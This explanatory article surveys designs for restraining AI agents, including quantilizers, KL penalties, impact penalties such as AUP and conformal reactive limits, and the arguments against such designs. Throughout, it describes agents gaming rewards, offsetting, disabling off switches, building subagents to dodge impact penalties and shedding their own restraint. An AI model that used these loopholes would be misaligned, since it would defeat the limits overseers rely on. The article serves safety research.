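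The bound can also be much too pessimistic. Gillen cites a theoretical bound of about 16% on the error of a program for recognizing handwritten digits whose true error was about 1.8%. In the coding example, overestimating *k* by a factor of nine would make *q* three times as large as necessary and the agent less useful. Designers who noticed this might keep letting the agent search slightly harder until it did harm.

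Gillen illustrated the method with artificial data and did not test it on a working agent. The proposal also doesn't solve the problem of delegation, because a quantilizer might build or become a maximizer. Gillen accepts this and suggests a separate penalty for gaining much more power than expected.

### Goals with an upper and a lower limit

Jobst Heitzig and his colleagues want to avoid maximizing altogether. Their agents have *aspirations*, which are ranges of acceptable results. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of buying a total of ten apples or oranges for at most one euro each. Unlike a satisficer's threshold, an aspiration can also set an upper limit.

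The agent uses a model of its environment to calculate what average results it can still achieve from each situation. At every step it chooses actions, sometimes at random, so that the overall average stays within the acceptable range. Suppose it should deliver an average of 12 boxes. One route allows an average of 0 to 10 boxes, and another allows 15 to 30. The agent can aim for 10 on the first route and 15 on the second, and take the second with a probability of 40%. The average is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 15 = 12. Once on a route, the agent adopts that route's target and repeats the calculation.

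Dima and colleagues proved that this procedure always meets an achievable aspiration. The proof assumes that the agent has a correct model of its environment, and that the environment has a finite number of situations, none of which can occur twice. A warehouse robot might come close to meeting these conditions, but an agent with internet access would not.

An acceptable average can also come from unacceptable extremes. The designers give the example of an agent that has to restore the Earth's average temperature and does so by choosing at random between an ice age and runaway warming. They respond that usually only a few policies maximize a score but many satisfy an aspiration, so the agent can use additional safety criteria to choose among those that satisfy it.

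Finding good criteria is difficult. In another of the group's examples, an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can pick up to six a day. A rule meant to keep it away from extremes made it pick the maximum on the first two days. A similar rule made it do nothing for four days and then hurry. Both rules covered only one step at a time, so neither produced a steady two apples a day. The group suggests criteria that account for later steps, and advises against maximizing those as well.

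### The penalty that developers use

Developers of language models already use a related limit. They first train a *reference model* to predict text, much of it written by people. They then use reinforcement learning to increase the model's reward minus a penalty for straying from the reference model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) examined this method in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* and wrote that all leading language models were then trained with it.

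The penalty depends on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

*KL = sum over actions of (agent's probability) × ln(agent's probability / reference model's probability)*

The KL divergence is in units called nats. If an agent always takes an action that the reference model gives a one-in-ten probability, the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. If that probability is about one in 22,000, the divergence is 10 nats. The divergence is infinite if the agent ever takes an action that the reference model gives zero probability.

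*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the best policy under such a penalty. With β as the weight of the penalty, it is

*agent's probability ∝ reference model's probability × exp(reward/β)*

Suppose the reference model gives a harmful action a probability of one in a million, and a flawed reward gives that action one point more than the alternatives, which all earn the same reward. With β = 0.1, the harmful action becomes e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely relative to the alternatives, so the agent takes it about 2% of the time. With β = 0.05, the factor is e²⁰, and the agent takes it 99.8% of the time. Doubling the reward advantage would have the same effect as halving β.

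A quantilizer's limit of 1/*q* doesn't depend on how large the scores are, but a high enough reward for a harmful action outweighs this penalty. When Cohen and colleagues trained their own agents, an agent that found a strategy with a high enough reward effectively ignored a fixed penalty. They therefore gave each agent a strict KL budget instead.

### How an agent can stay close and still go wrong

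Cohen and colleagues argue that even a strict budget can fail, because the reference model only predicts what trusted people would do, and its predictions are uncertain. Suppose these people would never take a certain action, but the model's uncertainty leaves it a 1% probability. An agent that takes the action 1% of the time matches the reference model perfectly, even though the people would never take it.

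The problem is worst in new situations. An ideal predictor gives some weight to every possible explanation of people's past behavior, and more weight to simpler ones. One explanation is that people behave normally until some event that has never happened before, and from then on do whatever earns the most reward. Past behavior provides no evidence against this. If the explanation takes only 20 more bits to describe than the normal one, the predictor has to give it a relative weight of at least one in 2²⁰, or about a millionth.

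An agent could wait for a simple event that hasn't happened before and then maximize its reward, with a penalty of no more than about 14 nats. The penalty applies only once, because the predictor comes to predict the new behavior as the agent continues it. More training data helps very slowly, because it rules out only events that have already happened, and simple new events keep occurring, as developers of self-driving cars have found.

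To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained agents based on the language model Mixtral. Each agent played a teacher talking to a student, played by Mixtral itself, and earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agents learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. With 10 nats, the agents stayed silent only part of the time.

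The agents used much of their budget near the start, and staying silent after that used little more. In longer conversations with the same total budget, they were silent at least as often, even though their average divergence per word was lower. GPT-3.5, another language model, rated the untrained model's teaching above the 20-nat agents' in 88.7% of comparisons and above the 10-nat agents' in 84.7%.

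This supports the claim that an agent can switch to simple, inhuman behavior on a small budget. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who stays silent like this. But the agents exploited an ordinary flaw in the reward rather than waiting for a new kind of event, their silence did little harm, and Mixtral is not the ideal predictor in the theorem. The experiment makes the theoretical risk more plausible but does not show that current language models would behave dangerously.

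### Pessimistic models and mentors

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic reference model, which assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible explanation of human behavior. If three plausible explanations give an action probabilities of 30%, 20% and zero, the model gives it zero, and an agent allowed only a finite divergence from the model can never take it. As long as the true explanation is among the plausible ones, the agent stays at least as close to actual human behavior as it does to the model.

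When plausible explanations conflict, the probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. It asks less often as it learns. Nobody knows how to compute such a model efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues accept that any limit based on human behavior could hold back an agent more capable than people.

Cohen has since worked on a design that doesn't need a reference model. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) studies an agent whose rewards always lie between 0 and 1 but which believes a very large loss is possible. The agent has more to lose by trying something unfamiliar if its past rewards have been high. Suppose its usual method reliably earns 0.9, and it believes a new scheme will earn 1 except for a one-in-1,000 chance of losing 1,000 points. The new scheme's expected reward is 0.999 − 1 = −0.001, so the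 agent keeps to its usual method.

The agent also has an anticipatory limit, which hands control to a trusted mentor whenever the agent's predicted reward falls below a fixed threshold. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent's average performance catches up with that of its best mentor over time. They also proved that the agent's optimizing never causes a sufficiently simple kind of event unless a mentor has already caused one of that kind. The second result relies on mentors who avoid disasters themselves, and it doesn't cover disasters that take a long description to define.

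## Penalizing an agent's impact on its surroundings

Impact regularization lowers each plan's score in proportion to how much the agent predicts the plan would change the surroundings, whether or not anyone has recognized the change as harmful. Unlike a quantilizer, it doesn't limit how hard the agent searches for a good plan.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain the aim with two examples. An agent crossing a room can break a vase that stands in the shortest path, or it can lose a little time and walk around it. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs. A ban on irreversible actions would save the vase but also prevent the omelette. A penalty can save the vase and still allow the omelette, because the shortcut earns only a little extra reward and the omelette earns a lot. At each step the agent receives

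*total reward = task reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)*

The *baseline* is the state used for comparison, *d* measures how far the current state deviates from it, and β is the weight of the penalty.

### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tried it in a *gridworld*, a small simulated world of squares, in which a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent penalized for every departure from the starting state has a reason to take the dish off the belt, behavior the researchers call *interference*.

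The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent gets no penalty for it. But this baseline creates a different problem when the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so a rescued vase counts as a deviation from the baseline for as long as it stays whole. The agent scores highest if it collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Undoing the task's benefit in this way is a form of *offsetting*.

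*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline*, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized only once for rescuing the vase, and putting it back doesn't cancel that penalty. This baseline alone misses delayed effects, such as a vase breaking some time after the agent puts it on the belt. To account for them, the agent has to simulate what would happen if it acted now and then stopped, and compare that with what would happen if it did nothing at all.

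### Measuring the change

One possible measure is whether the agent can still return to the baseline. But this gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. *Relative reachability* instead measures how many states the agent has put out of reach. Let R(x; y) be 1 if the agent can get from state x to state y and 0 if it can't. (A discounted version gives lower values to states that take longer to reach.) For a current state s and a baseline b,

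*d(s; b) = (1 / number of states) × sum over all states y of max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)*

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which Turner and colleagues proposed, replaces states with goals. The designers give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random and don't have to include the true objective. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could earn over time on auxiliary goal *i* after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ mean doing nothing. Then

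*total reward = R(s, a) − λ × (sum of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|) / (sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅))*

where R is the task reward and λ is the weight. Breaking factory equipment makes many different goals harder to reach, and the true objective is probably among them.

Suppose an agent could still earn 10 points on each of three auxiliary goals after doing nothing. An action that cuts the first to 4, raises the second to 12 and leaves the third unchanged has a penalty of (6 + 2)/30, or about 0.27, before weighting. AUP counts gains as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from disabling its off switch. If people are about to switch the agent off, disabling the switch would increase what it could earn on almost every goal.

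### The weight at which the choice flips

Suppose a robot earns 50 points for delivering a parcel and loses 1 point per step. It can deliver the parcel in 4 steps, breaking a vase on the way, or in 6 steps without breaking anything. The robot can stand in ten places, the vase can be whole or broken, and the parcel can be delivered or not, which makes 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 states. Neither the delivery nor the breakage can be reversed.

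Delivering the parcel makes the 20 undelivered states unreachable, so the relative reachability penalty is 20/40 = 0.5. If the robot also breaks the vase, only 10 states remain reachable and the penalty is 0.75. If the whole penalty is applied once, the short path scores 46 − 0.75β, the long path scores 44 − 0.5β, and staying put scores 0.

| Weight β | Short path | Long path | Staying put | Choice |
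|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 43 | 42 | 0 | Breaks the vase |
| 20 | 31 | 34 | 0 | Takes the long path |
| 100 | −29 | −6 | 0 | Does nothing |

The robot switches to the option with the smaller penalty once β exceeds (46 − 44)/(0.75 − 0.5) = 8, the point where the extra penalty cancels the extra reward. Above β = 44/0.5 = 88, it stops delivering parcels, so the useful weights lie between 8 and 88.

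That range can be much narrower. If the careful path takes 18 steps, only weights between 56 and 64 work. A designer who starts at 200 and keeps halving the weight would see the robot do nothing at 100 and break the vase at 50. If the careful path takes 20 steps, no weight works, because any weight high enough to make the shortcut worse than the careful path also makes the robot prefer doing nothing.

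Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, warn that lowering the penalty's weight in fixed steps can take an agent straight from inaction to unsafe behavior. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that designers may not notice when they have left the safe range, because some effects take a long time to appear.

### Results in gridworlds

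Krakovna and colleagues compared the baselines and measures over 20 runs each. With the starting-state baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi away from the customer. With the inaction baseline, agents using discounted relative reachability put the vase back on the belt. In a third world, the shortest path pushed a box into a corner, where it stayed stuck. Agents penalized only for making the baseline state unreachable took that path, because pushing the box in any direction was irreversible. Relative reachability and attainable utility with the stepwise baseline avoided all three problems.

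These successes depended on favorable conditions. The researchers gave the agents a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing. They also chose the weight β by trying eight values and keeping the one with the best true performance, which includes safety. Designers can't use this method if they have no way to measure side effects.

Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds in which the agent had to avoid trapping a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

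| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, stepwise baseline, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
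| AUP, stepwise baseline, no planning model | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, stepwise baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The auxiliary goals were random, and in the crate world five of them were enough. This supports the idea that damaging one goal usually damages many others.

The agent without a planning model shows why delayed effects matter. It compared disabling the switch now with doing nothing for one step, after which it could still disable the switch. In Turner and colleagues' simplified version of the problem, that comparison gives a penalty of 1. Comparing the action with being shut down instead gives a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, or 250 at the experiments' value of γ = 0.996.

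In these worlds, the agent never finished the task when the penalty weight λ was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the run, so the agent could earn nothing more on any auxiliary goal, and the penalty before weighting was 1. The reward for finishing was also 1, so the net reward was 1 − λ, which is negative when λ exceeds 1.

### The SafeLife experiments

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) moved from gridworlds, which have only dozens of states, to SafeLife, a game with billions. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbors are alive. The agent earned reward for tasks such as building gray patterns or removing red cells. The researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed green cells, which the reward ignored.

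Learning many auxiliary goals would have taken too long, so the agent used one. It first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into a single number. That number, which had no intended meaning, became the auxiliary reward. The researchers compared the agent with one trained by the same standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), but without a penalty.

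| Task | Side effects compared with PPO | Reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, easier version | 27.8% | Higher |
| Removing red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Building patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Building patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

The AUP penalty reduced side effects in every task, but the size of the reduction varied widely. Even on the easier building task, another set of runs with the same settings produced just over half as many side effects as PPO. A cruder penalty on every changed cell prevented more side effects than AUP in the second and third tasks, but the agent earned less reward. In the last task, where cells changed by themselves, the agent with the cruder penalty usually earned no reward.

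Raising the final weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the AUP agent more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving. Using four or eight auxiliary goals gave poor results, which the researchers had not expected and could not explain. They also note that the agent can still do serious damage while it is learning.

### When doing nothing is a bad comparison

The stepwise baseline assumes that doing nothing is safe. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that the agent would then receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but experts would have to design such a default for each kind of task.

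This baseline also removes the incentive for offsetting that people want. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. Wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't cancel that penalty.

One proposed fix is to return to the inaction baseline and keep rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays completed, so that it has no reason to undo its work. But this also gives the agent a reason to avoid being switched off. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal diagram of the task instead. The agent would be allowed to undo other changes, such as the open door, but not consequences of reaching the goal, such as the rescued vase staying whole. This requires a task with a clear goal state and a correct causal diagram.

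A more basic problem is that a small change can do far more harm than a large one. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It would prefer to release a small amount of poison rather than a larger amount of oxygen. If the penalty had a high weight, the agent would shut the plant down, and with a lower weight it would still favor the poison.

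Better prediction can make an impact penalty work less well. Almost any movement eventually alters the weather, so an agent that could foresee this would be penalized heavily for every action. Naiff and Goel recount Stuart Armstrong's example of an AI that works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will significantly change the planets' orbits within a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial in comparison. Designers can reduce the problem by measuring broader features of the world, or by comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of single predicted futures. They still have to decide which features matter to people, which is some of the work the penalty was meant to avoid.

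### The subagent loophole

Relative reachability and AUP measure what the agent itself can do. Armstrong found that an agent could exploit this by building a second agent, or *subagent*, and collected the argument in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020).

Suppose an agent could earn 10 points on an auxiliary goal by doing nothing. It builds a powerful subagent that shares its main goal and could help it earn 50. The subagent then restricts the agent so that it can again earn only 10. The measured penalty is close to zero, yet the subagent is free to change the world. *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* points out that a powerful subagent has many ways to adjust the agent's expected rewards like this, and that the method also works with the inaction baseline.

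Naiff and Goel explain that the loophole works only if the agent can build the subagent without incurring a large penalty and doesn't control the subagent when it starts acting. The loophole works against penalties on gains in ability but not against penalties on losses. Penalizing only losses isn't safe either, because an agent that is free to gain power can change a great deal while keeping all its own options open. An agent could also avoid a penalty on gains by persuading a person to act for it instead of building a subagent.

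Armstrong and Levinstein's earlier measure avoids this loophole by tracking the world instead of the agent's abilities. It tracks perhaps billions of features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange, and counts a change in them the same whoever causes it. Another possible fix is to use the agent's own task as the auxiliary goal. Anything the subagent achieves for the agent would then count as something the agent can attain, so a useful subagent should raise the penalty. Both fixes require the agent to predict correctly what the subagent will do.

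### Penalties for language-model agents

AI agents that use language models cause side effects often enough for a practical penalty to be useful. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) found unauthorized side effects in 15.2% of runs. But these agents work in settings with far too many states to compute relative reachability. Some research continues on small problems, including *Learning to Undo* (2025), whose method penalizes each action in proportion to its estimated irreversibility but needs a table entry for every combination of state and action.

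*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) presents the closest adaptation of AUP. It replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from other models, called overseers. The penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for an action and for a cautious default. As in the parcel example, the agent switches to the default when the penalty's weight reaches the action's advantage over the default divided by the action's penalty.

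The method also adjusts the weight during use. After each action, it adds the step size times (observed loss − target rate) to the weight. With a step size of 0.1 and a target of 10%, one avoidable violation raises the weight by 0.09 and each clean action lowers it by 0.01, so nine clean actions offset one violation.

Overman and Bayati tested this in a text adventure game that offers ethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each action for concerns such as harm and honesty. The default was the available action with the fewest violations.

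| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The method roughly halved violations with little or no loss of reward, although there were only ten runs per setting and rewards varied widely between them. It combines an anticipatory limit, which acts on predicted concern, with a reactive one, which tightens after a violation. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling a long-run rate is a poor defense against very rare catastrophes. The overseers looked for named kinds of wrongdoing, so the test provides little evidence about harms that nobody has thought of.

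Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, moved further from the original idea by penalizing forbidden actions during training. They listed these actions by hand, whereas impact regularization is supposed to work without such a list. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, a small language model trained this way averaged 0.66 violations per run, compared with 3.71 for one trained only on results. Both rarely completed the tasks (9.7% and 12.2% of the time, respectively), so the experiment doesn't show how the penalty would affect a capable agent's performance. Models trained with the penalty but no reward for results learned to do nothing.

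Other designs are based only on whether an action can be undone. *POLAR* (2026) gives a tool call a high score if another call can reverse it, a lower score if another call can only partly make up for it, and zero if its effects have already left the system. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) trains a controller by restarting from the same saved situation and trying different kinds of action. The controller learns when an agent should ask the user, search for information, or make a reversible or irreversible change.

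Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, label each tool by its effect. Sending an email counts as destructive because the sender cannot make the recipients forget it. They trained small language models on examples of an agent asking for confirmation before any destructive call. The models learned to do this with familiar tools, but the habit carried over only partly to new ones. Models that never saw the labels had tied the habit to the tools' names and lost much of it when the names changed. Adding examples of mistakes to avoid did not help.

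### Predicting change without predicting harm

An impact penalty acts before anything goes wrong, based on predicted change rather than predicted harm. Unlike a monitor such as ProbGuard, it does not need experts to name the unsafe states, so the agent can avoid breaking a vase without knowing that anyone values it. But it also penalizes harmless changes. In the parcel example, the penalty is 0.5 for the delivery alone, and breaking the vase adds only 0.25.

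The penalty can prevent only the side effects that the agent's model predicts. Suppose the robot is certain to break the vase if it takes the short path, but its model puts the chance at 10%. The expected extra penalty falls from 0.25 to 0.025, so the robot stops taking the short path at a weight of 80 instead of 8. At a weight of 20, it would take the short path and break the vase. If the model leaves out the vase, the expected extra penalty is zero, and the robot would take the short path at any weight.

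Naiff and Goel add that an agent's idea of a small impact may diverge from people's as it learns more about the world. An agent that can change its own model would also have a reason to adopt one in which its preferred plan appears harmless. They consider these problems as important as the choice of baseline and measure, but found little research on either problem.

An agent that can't predict effects well may do better by responding to a fixed early warning, much as an athlete responds to hot skin. A "destructive" label on a tool is one such warning. The agent can respond to it without working out what the call will do, because the person who wrote the label has already predicted the effect. The label will delay some harmless deletions and miss harm that builds up from many calls that are each easy to undo.

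## The case against built-in limits

Mild optimization and impact penalties protect people only as long as the agent keeps to them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI, argue that a very capable agent would not stay restrained. A separate argument is that limits should be reactive, so that the agent works at full effort and restricts itself only when losses appear.

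### Why a lazy AI might not stay lazy

Yudkowsky and Soares call a restrained agent "lazy". In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that an AI too lazy to outwit its programmers would be much less dangerous. But they give several reasons to expect that the laziness wouldn't last.

One objection to built-in limits is that the same effort achieves more as an agent becomes more capable. A limit of ten hours per task would stop an agent that needs 1,000 hours to take over a company's computers. If the agent becomes a hundred times faster at such work, the takeover takes ten hours and the limit allows it. Yudkowsky and Soares think many unambitious people resemble the slower agent. They ask such people whether they would wipe out malaria if a friendly genie offered to do it and listed all the side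 effects. *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* adds that many people who seem lazy grab resources eagerly in a board game.

A lazy agent may also delegate. An agent that hates work has a good reason to create a hard-working servant, and one that merely doesn't care how the job gets done has no objection to creating one. For a very capable agent, this may be as easy as doing the job. *Can we just make it lazy?* argues that such an agent might also "cure" itself of laziness, if that took little effort. This is similar to an athlete taking a stimulant to suppress fatigue.

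Developers could try to train an AI to be lazy by penalizing it whenever it worked too hard or persisted too long on practice problems. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that this would produce only "a surface patch": the AI would talk and behave like a lazy person, but the restraint would not be part of all its planning. They expect the restraint to wear away as developers pushed the AI to do something as hard as curing cancer, or as the AI modified itself. Their main reason is that pushing the world in one direction is a simple and stable way to plan, while pushing only a little, not too precisely, and never building anything that pushes harder is more complicated.

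Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that companies would try to build in such limits. Users don't want an AI that is lazy about their requests, and developing new medical treatments takes initiative and persistence. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, some AIs have acted a bit lazy, and the labs retrained them to try harder.

### What supports each claim

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The same effort achieves more as capability grows | Follows from what capability means |
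| A lazy agent may build or become a hard worker | Thought experiments, and a mathematical argument about satisficers |
| Training would produce only a surface habit | A general lesson that Yudkowsky and Soares draw from past research |
| Companies prefer persistent AIs | Commercial reasoning, and a report of retraining that names no models |

It is hard to dispute that limits on time or computing loosen as an agent becomes more capable. But a quantilizer's limit doesn't loosen when the agent gets faster, because it restricts how far the agent's choices can depart from the base distribution.

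Armstrong's mathematical argument about delegation, in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, proves that a satisficer's rule permits the agent to become a maximizer, but not that the agent will.

The claim about training matters most for AI agents built from language models, and it has the least direct support. Yudkowsky and Soares give examples of how little control developers have. xAI's Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler" after the company told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and Google's Gemini drew racially diverse Nazis, probably because of instructions to portray diversity. These incidents show that simple instructions can have unintended effects, but they are weak evidence about whether an AI would abandon a restraint that developers had trained into it. The prediction also concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, so success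 with today's agents would not refute it. Likewise, a limit that would fail in a superintelligence could still stop a current agent from deleting someone's files.

The commercial claim is plausible, but some customers have reasons to pay for restraint. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, imagine a hospital that uses a language model to answer clinical questions. Its contract allows no more than 5% of the released answers to fail an automatic check of doses, drug conflicts and cited guidelines. Such a contract would reward a company for restraint, but only for restraint that the customer can measure.

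### Replies from researchers on mild optimization

Researchers who work on mild optimization take the delegation problem seriously. *Mild optimization* describes satisficing as reflectively consistent but not *reflectively stable*, meaning that a satisficer approves of its own way of thinking but also of others, including maximizing. It could move toward maximizing without creating a second agent or completely rewriting itself. At many points in its reasoning, it could pick the highest-ranked option as easily as a random good one, and each time it picks the top one, it adds optimization pressure.

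*Mild optimization* suggests counting the optimization done by anything the agent builds as the agent's own. A mild agent could then build a second agent only if that agent was equally mild. This would close a gap similar to the subagent loophole in impact penalties. However, nobody has a reliable way to measure the optimization in a program the agent has just written. Quantilizers are a partial answer because they rarely build maximizers when doing so is unlikely under the base distribution. The page still treats stability as the main unsolved part of the problem.

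Another possible remedy is an upper limit. A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed an agent that scores 1 if it expects to make between 8 and 11 paperclips, and 0 otherwise. Becoming a paperclip maximizer would overshoot that range, so the agent would prefer to stay as it is. Armstrong replied that this agent is already a maximizer with a bounded score. It would have no reason to build a machine that makes endless paperclips, but it might accept one that went to extremes to keep the count within the range.

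Simple patches can also backfire. According to Armstrong's thread, if designers required a satisficer never to let its expected result fall below the target, it could blind itself as soon as it got there, because its expectation could never fall without new information.

*Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* (2024), from Jobst Heitzig's group, addresses the surface-habit problem by requiring programmers to write the agent's decision algorithm instead of letting it emerge from training. The agent can still learn how the world works, but in a separate component. Because the restraint doesn't come from training, training can't weaken it. The requirement rules out agents in which a single neural network does everything, so it doesn't help with most language-model agents. The group also leaves delegation aside, noting in a footnote that a rule against causing other agents to maximize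 is beyond the project's current scope.

In theory, an agent's restraint doesn't have to weaken over time. Dima and colleagues note that an agent that starts as a satisficer under their algorithm can become one that avoids maximizing in more situations than a satisficer would. But none of these replies includes a test in which a trained agent could have removed its own limit but kept it.

### Tightening only after losses

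An agent with an anticipatory limit does somewhat less work even on harmless tasks, and stopping early can forfeit reward that it could have earned safely. A reactive limit can avoid these losses by restraining the agent only when results get worse.

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, give a simple rule for doing this. The agent has a control setting, λ, and higher values make it more aggressive. After each step, the agent observes a loss between 0 and 1 and updates the setting:

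*new λ = old λ + η × (ε − loss)*

Here ε is the target loss and η sets how fast the agent adjusts. Overman and Bayati adjust the weight of their penalty in much the same way.

In one of the paper's examples, a robot picks items off a conveyor belt. The setting is the speed of the belt, and the loss is the share of items the robot fails to grasp. Suppose the target is 5% and η is 0.1. If the robot misses 20% of the items in one step, the speed falls by 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015. A step with no misses raises it by 0.005, so three such steps cancel the reduction.

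The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. Total loss can exceed the target only by as much as the setting has fallen, divided by η. The setting can't fall far, because once it is low enough to be safe, losses average no more than the target and the rule stops lowering it. If λ₁ is the starting setting, λₛ is a safe setting and K is the number of steps that a safe setting may need to take effect, then after *t* steps (for any *t* of at least K)

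*average loss ≤ ε + ((λ₁ − λₛ)/η + K)/t*

Suppose the belt starts at a speed of 0.5, a speed of 0.1 is safe, and K is 1. The extra term is then (4 + 1)/*t*. The average loss is at most 10% after 100 steps and 5.05% after 10,000.

The bound holds even when predictions are inaccurate, which is the method's main advantage over an anticipatory limit. Lekeufack and colleagues tested this with a simulated stock trader. When its forecasts were misleading, the controller still kept losses at the chosen limit. When the forecasts were good, it earned high returns within the same limit. But the bound holds only if a safe setting exists, and Lekeufack and colleagues acknowledge that establishing this requires knowledge of the particular task.

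Others have begun to apply related methods to language models. *CORA* (2026) uses a risk budget chosen by the user to limit the rate of harmful actions by agents that operate mobile phones.

### Why a good average is not enough

In another of Lekeufack and colleagues' tests, a simulated robot crossed a busy area among pedestrians whose movements came from a real video. The controller's target was to keep the robot, on average, at least 2 meters from the nearest person.

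| Planner | Time to cross | Average distance | Closest approach | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for being near people | 8.6 s | 4.1 m | 0.16 m | Yes |
| Controller, η = 50 | 20.0 s | 3.3 m | 0.61 m | Yes |
| Controller, η = 100 | 17.4 s | 3.8 m | 1.14 m | No |
| Controller, η = 1,000 | 16.2 s | 3.6 m | 1.27 m | No |
| Always cautious | Never arrived | 6.3 m | 2.27 m | No |

When it adjusted fast enough, the controller avoided collisions and still reached the goal, which the cautious planner never did. This is a good result for a reactive limit, though it comes from a single video. But all five planners met the target for average distance from people, including the two that hit someone. Long stretches far from anyone raised those two planners' averages, but did not make the collisions less harmful.

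The same problem arises whenever a loss is permanent. A 1% target allows an agent 100 complete losses in 10,000 steps, and any one of them could be the deletion of the only copy of a database. Lowering the target doesn't solve this, because with the conveyor belt's numbers, the extra term allows losses adding up to 5 even if the target is zero. Designers could rule out those losses by starting the agent at a setting they already know is safe and never raising it, but that would be an anticipatory limit.

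Khosravi and Huo make this objection to methods that control long-run averages: "averages cannot retire an incident that has already occurred". Their own method withholds answers until it has enough evidence that a confidence threshold is safe. With high probability, its limit on the failure rate then holds at all times. The limit still includes an allowance, which is largest when the model has released few answers. Halving the allowance takes roughly four times as many released answers. The limit also covers only failures that the automatic check can recognize.

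Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most learning algorithms with performance guarantees assume an agent can recover from every mistake. When harm is irreparable, they explain, the agent must avoid it at every step, and its chance of doing so is the product of its chances at each step. An agent that is 99.9% safe per step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. If its risk per step falls to a tenth of that but it takes 100,000 steps, its chance of getting through them all falls below 0.01%.

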